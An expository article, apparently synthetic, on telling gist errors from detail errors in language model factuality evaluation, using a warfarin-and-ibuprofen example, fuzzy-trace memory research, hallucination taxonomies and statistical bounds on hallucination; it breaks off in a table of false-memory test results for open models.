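# Gist Errors and Detail Errors in Language Model Factuality Evaluation

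## What separates a gist error from a detail error

A language model makes a gist error when it gets the main point of an answer wrong, and a detail error when it gets the main point right but a date, a name or a number wrong. Most factuality scores count the two equally.

### A worked example

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a model whether they may take ibuprofen for a sore back. A correct answer might make these ten claims:

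1. A person on warfarin should not take ibuprofen unless a doctor has said it is all right.
2. Warfarin lengthens the time blood takes to clot.
3. Ibuprofen is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID).
4. NSAIDs affect the way platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, do their work.
5. Warfarin by itself can cause major bleeding.
6. Paracetamol (acetaminophen) is safe with warfarin at the lowest dose that controls the pain.
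7. People on warfarin need regular blood tests.
8. The amount of vitamin K in food can change warfarin's effect.
9. US regulators approved warfarin in 1954.
10. A usual starting dose of warfarin is 5 mg once a day.

Claims 1 and 6 follow the advice to patients in *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, from Britain's National Health Service. Claims 2 and 4 match the explanation in Harvard Health's *Bad mix*. The others agree with RemedyRepack's *Warfarin Sodium tablets (crystalline), for oral use* (2026), a US prescribing label. The label also lists ibuprofen among the drugs that raise the risk of bleeding and gives the usual starting dose as 2 to 5 mg once daily.

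Now change one claim at a time:

- **Version A** replaces claim 1 with "A person on warfarin can safely take ibuprofen."
- **Version B** gives the year of approval in claim 9 as 1964.
- **Version C** gives the starting dose in claim 10 as 50 mg once a day.

Each version has nine true claims and one false one, so a score that only counts claims is the same for all three. But the consequences for someone who believes the answer differ greatly. Version A encourages a person to do something that raises their risk of bleeding. The European Society of Cardiology's *Risk of internal bleeding doubles when people on anticoagulants take NSAID* describes a study in which researchers at Aarhus University Hospital used Danish registries to follow 51,794 people who took anticoagulants for a blood clot between 2012 and 2022. Bleeding was 2.09 times as likely while people were also taking an NSAID, and 1.79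 times as likely with ibuprofen. Bleeding in the brain was 3.22 times as likely with NSAIDs. Because these ratios come from registry data rather than a trial, part of the difference may reflect which patients doctors choose to give painkillers to. But the researchers found a similar pattern across several anticoagulants, including warfarin, and the advice to patients is consistent with these findings.

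Believing version B would harm nobody, but believing version C could, because 50 mg is ten times the correct figure and five times the top of RemedyRepack's range for typical maintenance doses (2 to 10 mg a day).

### Working definitions

An evaluator splits a long answer into atomic claims, which are short standalone statements. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) define an "atomic fact" as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. They evaluate units smaller than a sentence because about 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in their tests mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict on a whole sentence would often mislead. They explicitly assume that every atomic fact carries equal weight.

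How to split an answer into claims is partly a matter of choice. Claim 1 above contains a prohibition and an exception, which a stricter evaluator might count as two claims. Splitting can also change what a model said, for example by turning "X is likely true" into the stronger statement "X is true". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) warn against this in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*.

The word "hallucination" has had several meanings. As Liu and colleagues recount, machine translation researchers first used it for output unrelated to the source text. In work on summarization, it came to cover any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. Later writers widened it again to include fluent content that is false about the world. Suppose a source passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model answers, "he is fictional and has no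 real address." The answer contradicts the source but is right about the world, so it is a hallucination in the summarization sense but not in the later one. Here, a hallucination is a plausible model statement that is false or unsupported by its source, which covers both senses.

Liu and colleagues then give a formal definition that fits all these uses. The evaluator chooses a reference for what is true (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Let *C(y)* be the set of atomic claims in an output *y* to an input *x*. A truth function *T(x, c)* assigns each claim *c* the value true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if and only if *T(x, c)* = false for at least one *c* in *C(y)*. By this test, versions A, B and C all hallucinate, and none does so more than another. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025)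 uses much the same threshold when it applies its theory of errors to hallucination, placing an output in the error set if it contains one or more plausible falsehoods.

*HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses a different threshold. Its human annotators label an otherwise sound answer with some inaccurate information "no hallucination" and record the inaccurate passage separately. Version B would presumably pass under that rule, and version A would fail. Two evaluations could therefore publish different hallucination rates for the same answers even if their annotators agreed on every fact.

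A gist error makes the bottom-line meaning of an answer wrong for the question asked. A detail error is a mistake in a particular, such as a date, name, number, quotation or citation, that leaves the bottom-line meaning right. In most cases, the test is whether correcting the false claim changes the answer to the question. Correcting version A changes the answer from yes to no, while correcting version B leaves it the same.

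A wrong name or number can be a gist error, so errors should not be sorted by their grammatical form. In an example from *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025), the question is which tribe Geronimo led, and the altered answer says Sioux instead of Apache. Only the name is wrong, but it is the only information requested, so the error is one of gist. Similarly, version B would contain a gist error if the question had been when the United States approved warfarin.

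A wrong number can also change the main point indirectly, through a comparison with another number. One example in Liu and colleagues concerns an invented company that reported quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion against analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary gives the correct revenue but says the company beat expectations, which is a gist error even though the figure is right. If the summary had instead given the right expectation but put revenue at $2.2 billion, the company would still have missed expectations, and the mistake would be a detail error. The same type of mistake would become a gist error at $2.4 billion, because the company would appear to have beaten expectations.

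An omission is neither a gist error nor a detail error. If the model left out claim 1 and kept the other nine, nothing in the answer would be false, but the person with the sore back would still not know what to do. To measure omissions, evaluators need factual recall, the share of the facts an answer should contain that appear in it. Its counterpart, factual precision, is the share of an answer's atomic claims that evidence supports.

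The terms gist and verbatim come from research on human memory, chiefly fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store the meaning of an experience separately from its surface form. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* illustrates this with a list of words. Someone who read "pine, oak, willow" may remember those exact words (a verbatim trace) or only that they read the names of a few trees (a gist trace). In *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, which applies the theory to flu vaccination, gist is the bottom-line meaning of information at a reduced level of precision. Psychologists use gist to refer to something in a person's mind, whereas the definitions above concern a text and a question and do not assume that a language model stores meaning and wording separately.

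### Specificity, importance and severity

People who call an error "just a detail" may mean that the claim was very precise, that it was beside the point, or that the error did no harm. An error can have any one of these properties without the others.

A claim is more specific when it rules out more possibilities. "Born in London" is more specific than "born in England" because everyone born in London was born in England, but not vice versa. More specific claims have more ways to be wrong. A model that guesses someone's birthday at random will be right about one time in 365, compared with about one time in four if it guesses only the season. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June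 and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three answers would still have been wrong if rounded to a season.

The same check separates the two numerical errors in the warfarin example and shows that how specific a claim is doesn't determine how far off it is. In version B, 1964 is wrong, but "the middle of the twentieth century" is right. In version C, even the less specific statement is wrong, because the daily dose has changed from a few milligrams to several tens of milligrams.

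Wanner and colleagues grade claims as vital, okay or less important according to how much they matter to answering the user's query, regardless of whether they are true. If the query is how many planets the solar system has, a model that says nine has got the vital claim wrong, while one that says eight but swaps Earth and Venus in the order has made a peripheral mistake. The grading works best when a question has one answer. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the claims in unaltered responses, it marked about 4 of 22 as vital for questions of that sort, and about 11 of 29 for open-ended requests such as a biography. In a biography, there may be no settled answer to whether a person's birthplace is more important than their occupation, and so no settled main point for an error to change. Wanner and colleagues also leave open where numerical weights for importance should come from.

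Severity is how much harm an error can do if someone acts on it. It depends on the subject and on what people do with the information, so an error in a precise claim can be severe or trivial. The number of planets is vital to the question about planets, but getting it wrong will harm hardly anyone. The condition "if someone acts on it" separates the size of the harm from the chance that it happens.

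| Version | False claim | Specificity | Importance to the ibuprofen question | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | Low | High | High |
| B | Approval in 1964 | High | Low | Negligible |
| C | Starting dose of 50 mg | High | Low | High |

Correcting the dose in version C leaves the advice about ibuprofen unchanged, so by the definitions above this is a detail error, like version B. It may still be the most dangerous of the three. RemedyRepack's label describes warfarin's therapeutic range as narrow and advises against routine loading doses (large first doses meant to speed up the effect), because they may cause more bleeding and do not protect against clots any sooner. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory reports that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, classes oral anticoagulants as high-alert medications, meaning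 that mistakes with them carry a heightened risk of harm. The slip is also plausible, since Pharmacy Times' *Preventing 10-Fold Dosage Errors* (2017) describes mix-ups between drug strengths that differ by a factor of ten as a common cause of error among health professionals, and gives the example of 50 mg of the steroid prednisone in place of 5 mg.

The chance of harm in this setting may still be small, even though the harm itself could be fatal. The person who asked about ibuprofen already takes warfarin, presumably at a dose that a doctor set and monitors with blood tests, and would have little reason to take a starting dose from this answer. They would also have to swallow twenty of the 2.5 mg tablets that the label covers to reach 50 mg.

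The error in version C becomes a gist error for a different reader, even though the text is the same. Someone with a new prescription, who wants to know how to take warfarin and mentions ibuprofen in passing, needs the dose as much as the warning. For that reader, "50 mg once a day" is a wrong answer to the question, and it is also far more likely to lead to an overdose. Psychologists would expect the category to depend on the reader. *The development and testing of a brief ('gist-based') supplementary colorectal cancer screening*, a study of a health leaflet, treats gist as subjective and affected by a person's values, emotional state and general world view. An evaluator can partly avoid this difficulty by judging every error against the question as written, but that does not help when the question leaves out what the person was trying to do, as short questions to a chatbot often do.

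Anyone using the distinction faces three questions. The first is whether errors from real models fall into the two kinds, and whether different judges classify the same error the same way. The second is whether metrics should report gist errors and detail errors separately, which would put version C in the same column as version B. The third is whether training can trade one kind for the other, that is, whether a model that gave fewer dates and doses would more often be right about the ibuprofen.

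## What memory research says about gist and verbatim recall

People often remember what something meant after they have forgotten how it was worded. According to the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, whose fuzzy-trace theory dates from the 1990s, the mind records the meaning and the wording in parallel, so the memory of the meaning does not come from the memory of the words. They disagreed with the usual explanation of the 1970s, which was that a listener works out the meaning from the wording and then forgets the wording.

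### Two traces of one experience

Some of the evidence that verbatim traces (of wording) and gist traces (of meaning) form in parallel comes from cases in which one forms without the other. People who see the word "doctor" too briefly to recognise it afterwards still respond faster to "nurse", so they took in some of its meaning without the wording. Nonsense syllables have the opposite effect because they have a form but no meaning. People do mistake new syllables for similar ones they studied, but unlike errors based on meaning, these errors are not stable over time.

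A studied word is a good cue for its verbatim trace, while a related word that was not studied is a better cue for the gist trace. Both traces support a "yes" to the studied word, but they conflict for the related one. Brainerd, Reyna and colleagues (2003) give the example of someone who saw COUCH and later has to judge whether they saw SOFA. SOFA seems familiar because its meaning matches, but it may also bring back the exact word COUCH, and the mismatch lets the person reject SOFA. The researchers call this recollection rejection.

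Verbatim traces also become inaccessible sooner than gist traces, so a false memory that rests on gist may outlast a true one that initially rested on the exact words. *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?* reports three experiments with 5- and 8-year-olds whose results fit this prediction.

Gist has several levels. For a sum of money, the coarsest gist is whether there is some or none, and the next is whether there is more or less than in another case. For a text, the levels run from the meaning of one sentence to conclusions that draw on general knowledge, so someone can remember the gist at one level and forget it at another. The same number can also have different gists, since a 20% chance of rain is low and a 20% chance of a heart attack is high. Adults tend to use the coarsest level that lets them do the task, and this habit also shapes their decisions.

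### Remembering a word that was not there

In 1959 James Deese read lists of 12 words to 50 undergraduates. The words on each list were all associated with one word that he left out. A list in this style might contain "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", but not "sleep". When the students recalled each list immediately afterward, they produced the missing word up to 44% of the time, depending on the list.

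Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the method in 1995, and psychologists now call it the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) procedure. With six of Deese's most productive lists, students recalled the missing word 40% of the time. In a second experiment, which used 15-word lists, participants took a recognition test and reported whether they could relive hearing a word ("remember") or were just confident that it had occurred ("know"). *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* recounts that they accepted missing words 81% of the time, close to the rate for words on the lists, and gave "remember" judgments 58% of the time.

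The procedure separates the two kinds of memory because people cannot have a verbatim trace of a word they did not hear. If they accept "sleep" more often than an unrelated new word, something other than a verbatim trace must be responsible. Researchers can then look for conditions that affect true and false recognition differently. *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory* found that the interval between study and test had opposite effects on true and false recognition.

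The "remember" judgments are hard to explain with a simple version of the theory, in which reliving an event indicates a verbatim trace. Reyna and Brainerd allow that a very strong gist can produce the same experience, which they call phantom recollection. This makes the theory fit the result, but it also means that researchers cannot tell from a memory's vividness which trace produced it.

A more direct method, conjoint recognition, changes the instructions. Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, describes three versions of the test: participants accept only studied words, only related words that they did not study, or both. The logic is easiest to see with a related new word, such as SOFA after COUCH. Let *R* be the probability that SOFA brings back COUCH exactly. If it does not, let *S* be the probability that the person accepts SOFA because its meaning matches,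 and let *b* be the probability of a guessed "yes" if that fails too. In a simplified form of the model, the chance of accepting SOFA is:

- (1 − *R*)[*S* + (1 − *S*)*b*] when the person should accept only studied words;
- *R* + (1 − *R*)[*S* + (1 − *S*)*b*] when they should accept only related new words.

The difference is *R* because someone who recalls COUCH knows that SOFA is new but related, so they reject it under the first instruction and accept it under the second. Suppose people accept 40% of such words under the first instruction and 65% under the second. Then *R* is 0.25 and, if nobody guesses, *S* is 0.40 / 0.75, or about 0.53. Researchers estimate guessing from responses to unrelated words, and the full model allows it to vary between instructions. Stahl and Klauer (2008) discuss extending a model of this kind to phantom recollection and mistaken rejections.

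These estimates assume that there are two processes, so they cannot show by themselves that two exist, and the DRM effect has other explanations. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* describes activation-monitoring theory, in which each word activates its neighbours in a network of associations. Activation builds up at "sleep", and people later fail to notice that the word came from their own thoughts. This account is compatible with fuzzy-trace theory, but it does not need a separate gist trace. Aust, Araujo and Stahl go further and interpret verbatim and gist memory in terms of exemplar familiarity. In models of that type, memory keeps a record of each experience, and a test word feels more familiar the more it resembles those records. Either one exact match or many partial matches can produce a "yes", so these models do not need a second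 store.

### Sentences and stories

Experiments with sentences give the two-store view better support. Reyna and Kiernan used sets of sentences such as "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table". They then tested memory for the original sentences and for unstated inferences, such as "The bird is under the table". If people derived the gist from the wording, those who recognised an original sentence should have been more likely to accept the inference too.

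Soon after presentation, people's acceptance of the original sentences was unrelated to their acceptance of inferences from them. After a week the relationship was positive, which fits the idea that verbatim traces had faded and people were using gist to judge both kinds of sentence. When the experimenters strengthened verbatim memory through repetition and tested it promptly, the relationship became negative, because a clear memory of the wording helps someone accept the original and reject the inference. These three patterns, all found with the same material, are hard to explain with a single memory that varies only in strength.

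Conjoint recognition has also worked with narratives. In one experiment, researchers estimated that on their first test, people used exact recollection to reject 49% of the false statements that fitted the gist of a story. The proportion rose under conditions that should make verbatim traces easier to retrieve, and repeated testing raised it most.

But results from word lists may not carry over to prose. In *Remembering words not presented in sentences*, Matzen and Benjamin found that people extract very different information from words in lists than from the same words in meaningful sentences. They warn against combining measures of false memory that look alike but come from different study conditions. Language model answers are more like the sentences and stories than like Deese's lists.

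### John Dean and the White House tapes

In June 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, testified to the Senate committee investigating the Watergate break-in. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings in such detail that some writers called him a human tape recorder. The committee then discovered that Nixon had been secretly recording conversations in the Oval Office. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compares Dean's accounts of two meetings with the published transcripts.

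The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury indicted only seven men for the break-in. Dean testified that Nixon began by praising his work and saying he was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. Dean also said he had warned Nixon that the cover-up might unravel. The transcript of the opening contains none of this, and later in the meeting Dean told Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Psychologists often score memory for gist by dividing a text into "idea units" and counting how many a person reproduces, much as evaluators now count atomic claims. Neisser judged that Dean's account of the opening would score little above zero, so it was wrong in gist as well as wording.

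Dean remembered the first hour of a meeting on 21 March 1973 much better, when he delivered a prepared report to Nixon. His testimony gave the gist of the report accurately, including his remark about a cancer on the presidency, but it added a warning that the cancer would kill the President. He forgot almost all of the next 45 minutes, after Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, came in. Nixon said repeatedly that day that he could get a million dollars for the burglars who were blackmailing the White House. Dean remembered the offer but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier.

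Neisser placed the truth of Dean's testimony at a deeper level than the gist of a conversation. Dean was right that there was a cover-up, that the people he named took part in it, and that Nixon knew about it and was willing to break the law to protect himself. Neisser thought that Dean had taken themes from many meetings and dramatised them as particular events. He coined the word "repisodic" for a memory that seems to be of one episode but represents a series of similar ones. Writers sometimes describe the case instead as one of right gist and wrong details. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), for example, summarise Neisser as finding that Dean's memory was wrong in many details but right about fundamentals.

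Whether Dean's mistakes were gist errors therefore depends on the question. The invented quotations are detail errors if the question is whether Nixon knew about the cover-up, but gist errors if it is what Nixon said on 15 September. Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean on the second question. His questioning did not settle the matter, and Neisser suspected that it made Dean more credible overall.

Neisser warned against generalising from one ambitious man with a stake in the story. But laboratory studies suggest that poor recall of conversation is normal. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin report that people recall between 0% and 20% of the idea units in a conversation after delays of minutes to weeks. One study found 14% after five minutes. What they do recall is more often right than wrong, but accuracy varies between studies. One found an error rate of 7%, while in another only 56% of the statements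 that people attributed to their partner were accurate. People can still distinguish exact transcriptions of what they heard from paraphrases. They evidently retain some of the wording, although they can seldom recall it without a precise cue. This is hard to reconcile with the older view that listeners discard the wording.

### Where the theory explains less

Schooler accepts fuzzy-trace theory as an account of the DRM effect but calls the resulting memory fuzzy rather than false. In this view, someone who wrongly identifies "sleep" as a studied word remembers the theme accurately, but too coarsely to rule out the word.

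In the standard misinformation experiment, people witness an event, receive false information about a detail, and later report what they saw. Suppose a witness sees a thief carrying a hammer and afterwards reads that it was a screwdriver. The witness may now have a new, false memory. Both versions have the same gist (a thief with a tool), so the strength of the witness's gist memory doesn't favor either one. The theory does predict that misinformation will make people accept the false detail more often and the true one less often, with the first effect larger. But Schooler argues that other theories make the same predictions without distinguishing verbatim from gist.

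Later evidence supports Schooler's view. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, a systematic review, notes that susceptibility to misinformation and to DRM lists correlate only very weakly, and that researchers suspect separate mechanisms. Brainerd and Reyna have kept to the broader claim, and *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and False Memory* explains diverse false memories through a single distinction between kinds of representation. *Simulating denial increases false memory rates for abuse unrelated information* offers one way to extend the theory, in which people fill the gaps from gist once verbatim traces fade, and so accept false information that fits it. That could explain why the witness no longer rejects the screwdriver, but not why they prefer it to the hammer.

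The objection matters for language models because a model can learn a false date from a false sentence in its training text. That error would resemble the effect of misinformation more than a fuzzy memory, and fuzzy-trace theory would do little to explain it even if models had two kinds of memory.

### What two stores would have to look like

Fuzzy-trace theory requires that researchers be able to dissociate two memory stores, one for wording (verbatim) and one for meaning (gist). Some change, such as a delay, should weaken verbatim memory while leaving gist memory largely intact, and another change should do the reverse. When both are available, verbatim memory should also be able to overrule gist memory, as when someone who remembers COUCH rejects SOFA.

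A model can accept a missing theme word without meeting this standard. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) obtained a false-alarm rate of 58.3% on DRM lists, close to the human rate of about 55%, using a single set of numerical word representations in which related words lie close together. A dissociation is more informative. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), for example, one memory component accepted the theme word and another rejected it.

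Evaluators can sort a model's errors into gist errors and detail errors even if the model doesn't store gist and detail separately. But if it has a single store for both, memory research gives no reason to expect that training could weaken its recall of details without also affecting its recall of the gist.

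## Whether the distinction sorts model errors

A principled division of errors into two classes should pass four tests. Raters should be able to apply it to a text, and the classes should have different causes, predict different harm and call for different remedies. Testing for harm requires experiments on readers, and testing remedies requires experiments on training. The first two tests require only the errors themselves and some knowledge of how models come to make them. Raters should be able to tell a gist error from a detail error if they have a precise rule and a precise question, but the causes of the two overlap.

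### Existing taxonomies

Hallucinations are commonly divided into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source cannot confirm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give examples from model-written summaries in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*. One summary contradicted its source by using the future tense ("will be") for a presentation that had already taken place. Another named a paralysed man Symeon, although the source did not name him. The wrong tense is a gist error for someone who hopes to attend, but a detail error for someone who wants to know what the programme was about. The name is a detail error unless the question is who the man was.

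Wang and colleagues also have an "interpretation" type for errors in a text's general meaning. This type comes closest to a gist error, but their example shows that how much such an error matters depends on the reader. A summary called a document a contract when it was a revision of a contract. That matters to someone deciding whether to sign it, but hardly at all to someone separating contracts from invoices.

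Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, checked answers against the web instead of a source document and sorted the errors into six types. Four of them cover claims that are wrong:

| Type | False claim about the footballer Lionel Messi | Gist error if the question is |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | He was born on 12 June 1987 (in fact 24 June) | What is Messi's birthday? |
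| Relation | He acquired the club PSG (in fact PSG acquired him) | Who bought whom? |
| Sentence | He was never captain of Argentina | Has Messi captained Argentina? |
| Invented | He is famous for his "airplane kick" | What is Messi's best-known move? |

The false claims are theirs, and the questions are added here. If the question were how old Messi is, all four would be detail errors, except that the wrong birthday would make his age wrong by a year for twelve days each June. The types describe how a claim departs from the evidence, but whether an error is a gist or detail error depends on how it affects the answer, so a single type can include both.

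The remaining two types are subjective claims ("the best soccer player in the world") and unverifiable ones, such as the claim that Messi enjoys singing to his family. Neither type counts as a gist error or a detail error, because nobody has shown such claims to be false.

Twenty students annotated 600 responses from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models for this work, two to each response. Agreement was 75.1% on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3% on the error's exact type. Entity errors made up 48.3% of the total, but the models are now old, so this figure is mainly of historical interest.

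*HAD* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) presents a later taxonomy of eleven types, which also covers omissions and failures to follow instructions. Its examples come with questions, so they are easier to sort. In one, the answer to "Where is Messi playing now?" is "Barcelona", which is out of date. The whole answer is wrong, so this is a gist error. In another, a model asked whom Mr Jones represents in *Animal Farm* correctly answers Tsar Nicholas II but then invents secret negotiations between him and the British government, which is a detail error. In a third, a model asked why tropical seas are turquoise attributes the colour to an invented underwater crystal network called the Sapphire Lattice. This is a gist error, whereas an invented book title in a biography of Messi would be a detail error, even though *HAD* would assign both to the same type.

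Xu and colleagues report 80.56% agreement between annotators, but the task was easier. GPT-4o had planted an error of a known type in each text, and the annotators judged whether the error fitted that type's definition instead of choosing among eleven types. None of these three groups asked raters to separate gist from detail, so their figures show only that people agree less on an error's type than on whether there is an error.

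### The implication test

Implication can make the distinction precise. A false claim is a detail error if it implies a coarser, true claim that can replace it in the answer with the question still answered. Otherwise it is a gist error. In the warfarin example, "approved in 1964" is a detail error because it implies "approved in the twentieth century", which is true, and the substitution does not make the advice about ibuprofen worse. "Barcelona" is a gist error because it implies only that Messi plays for a football club, which is true but does not answer the question of where he plays.

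To apply the rule, the evaluator should choose how to coarsen a claim without looking at the correct answer. A date might be coarsened to the month, the year and then the decade, and a place to the region and then the country. Without this restriction, the evaluator could get a true claim from any false one by adding the correct answer as an alternative. For example, "Geronimo led the Sioux" implies "Geronimo led the Sioux or the Apache", which is true and nearly answers the question, but only someone who already knew the answer could have written it.

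A wrong negation is normally a gist error. Ibuprofen either is or is not safe with warfarin, and no weaker claim would give a yes or no to someone who asked. The same mistake in an aside counts as a detail error because the answer still holds if the aside is removed, although "detail" is a poor label for a false "never".

The distinction also clearly sorts errors in numbers that are compared with a threshold. The company's revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of expectations of $2.3 billion. Misreporting the revenue as $2.2 billion is a detail error, because that figure implies "under $2.3 billion", which is true and still shows that the company missed expectations. A figure of $2.4 billion would be a gist error, since it implies no true claim that would show this.

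A model can also tell the right story about the wrong person. It might accurately describe how mould in a laboratory dish led to penicillin but credit Joseph Lister instead of Alexander Fleming. The coarser claim, that a British scientist noticed the mould, is true. It answers "How was penicillin discovered?" but not "Who discovered penicillin?" Like the wrong warfarin dose, such a detail error can do great harm, for example if an accurate account of how a fraud worked names the whistleblower as the culprit.

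The distinction fits lists less well. In another example from Xu and colleagues, the task is to name three pre-trained language models, and the answer given is BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF. TF-IDF is a formula for weighting words. Replacing TF-IDF with "a method of processing text" leaves two models where the user asked for three. The rule classifies this as a gist error, although partial credit would describe the answer better.

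The rule cannot classify an omission, because there is no false claim. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model asked to correct the spelling of "The dog barked loudley at it's foe" returns "The dog barked loudly." The correct sentence implies the model's sentence, so the output is true but too coarse for the task.

True details that mislead together are the hardest case. Suppose the person on warfarin reads that ibuprofen relieves back pain, that pharmacies sell it without a prescription and that many people take it every week. Every claim is true, but the reader will probably conclude that they can take it too. To catch the error, an evaluator has to write down the unstated conclusion as an extra claim and apply the rule to it. Evaluators may disagree about which conclusion readers would draw, so the rule helps them agree less here than in other cases.

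### The objection from purpose

As with the wrong warfarin dose, the same error can be a gist error for one reader and a detail error for another. Someone who asks "When was Messi born?" might be working out his age or planning a birthday post. The answer "12 June 1987" gets only the day wrong, so it could still be good enough for working out his age, but not for planning the post. A critic could therefore say that evaluators who call an error a detail error are only assuming what the reader wants the answer for.

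The reply is that an evaluation can fix the question, which also fixes the gist. For example, the gist of the answer to "How old is Messi?" is the same whoever asks. If a question is ambiguous, its author can add the purpose or state in advance the least precise answer that would be acceptable. Some question sets already list correct answers at several levels of detail. Someone still has to judge what counts as the gist, but they do so once, before seeing any model's answer, and other people can inspect their decision.

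This reply works for benchmarks, but less well for real conversations or for open-ended requests such as biographies.

### Why patternless facts set a floor on errors

The distinction would sort model errors by cause if models made detail errors because they had seen a fact too rarely, and gist errors because they reasoned badly. Kalai and colleagues support part of this explanation by proving that a well-calibrated model must make errors about some facts, even if every sentence in its training data is true.

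The argument starts with a simpler task than writing, judging whether a given statement is valid. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can be used to classify those above some threshold as valid. Kalai and colleagues apply this test to an equal mix of true statements and random errors. They show that the model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate on the test, so a model that cannot recognise false birthdays will also generate them.

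The next step concerns facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. A person's birthday can't be inferred from their name or from other people's birthdays, so a model can give it reliably only if it appeared in the training data. A method devised by Alan Turing estimates how often the model will encounter someone who was not in that data. The chance that the next item is new is about equal to the share of the sample made up of singletons, which are items that appear exactly once. Suppose ten birthday statements include four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about three obscure people. Three of the ten are singletons, so about 30% of further statements should concern somebody new.

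Let *N* be the number of training examples, *sr* the share of them that are singletons, and |*E*| the number of wrong answers available for each question. Let *δ* measure miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities the model assigns and those in the training data. With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies:

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

For birthdays, |*E*| is 364. If 20 million of 100 million training statements are singletons, *sr* is 0.2. The two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model (*δ* = 0) makes errors at least 18% of the time. The bound is informative only for a large sample. With ten statements, the third term alone is about 15, so the bound is negative and excludes no error rate.

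Less specific answers do not solve the problem by themselves. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can limit its error rate to roughly *sr* − *sr*/(|*E*| + 1). With the same singleton rate, that is just under 20% for birthdays. If the questions asked only for the season, |*E*| would be 3 and the rate would still be 15%, because a model that knows nothing about the person guesses the wrong season three times in four. Coarser answers help more when the model has other evidence for them. For example, it may infer from a composer's name and teachers that she was Polish without having read where she was born.

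A model can also get below the floor by declining to answer, but it then loses calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They suggest telling models to answer only if they are more than, say, 90% confident, then giving one point for a correct answer and deducting nine for a mistake. This would discourage bluffing, but it would penalize a wrong birthday as heavily as wrong advice about a drug.

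Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier form of the bound that did not cover prompts or abstention in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how far the bound's predictions hold in practice. They trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%.

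Miao and Kearns found the same relationship when they fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies. In one small T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40% and, as the theory predicts, worsened calibration. However, both datasets consist of structured facts with a fixed list of attributes, so they resemble birthdays much more than medical advice.

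The theory explains errors about rare details well. Three chatbots gave three different wrong titles and three wrong years when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation. The theory does not explain the incorrect 50 mg dose of warfarin, since the correct dose appears in many texts. It also does not explain the false claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, because the warning against combining them is common and also follows from what the two drugs do.

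Kalai and colleagues give other reasons for errors of this sort. A model may repeat a misconception from its training data, be given a question unlike those in that data, or be poor at the task. DeepSeek-V3 made a gist error when it gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 avoided the error by spelling out the word and counting one D.

Even so, the causes of errors correspond only loosely to the gist and detail classes. Facts that follow no pattern are mostly particulars, and most particulars in a long answer are beside the main point, so the rarity of such facts in the training data should produce more detail errors than gist errors in long answers. But if the question is when someone was born, getting the date wrong for the same reason is a gist error, because the class depends on the question and not on the fact or the training data that caused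 the error.

### False-memory tests on language models

The causes would separate more cleanly if models, like people in fuzzy-trace theory, kept one memory for wording and another for meaning. Researchers have looked for signs of this with the DRM procedure, which uses lists of words related to a theme word that is left out. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six open models 12 such lists and then asked about 168 words one at a time. They cite a 70% false recognition rate for theme words in people.

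| Model | Errors on missing theme words | Errors on unrelated new words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2, 72B | 0% | 0% |

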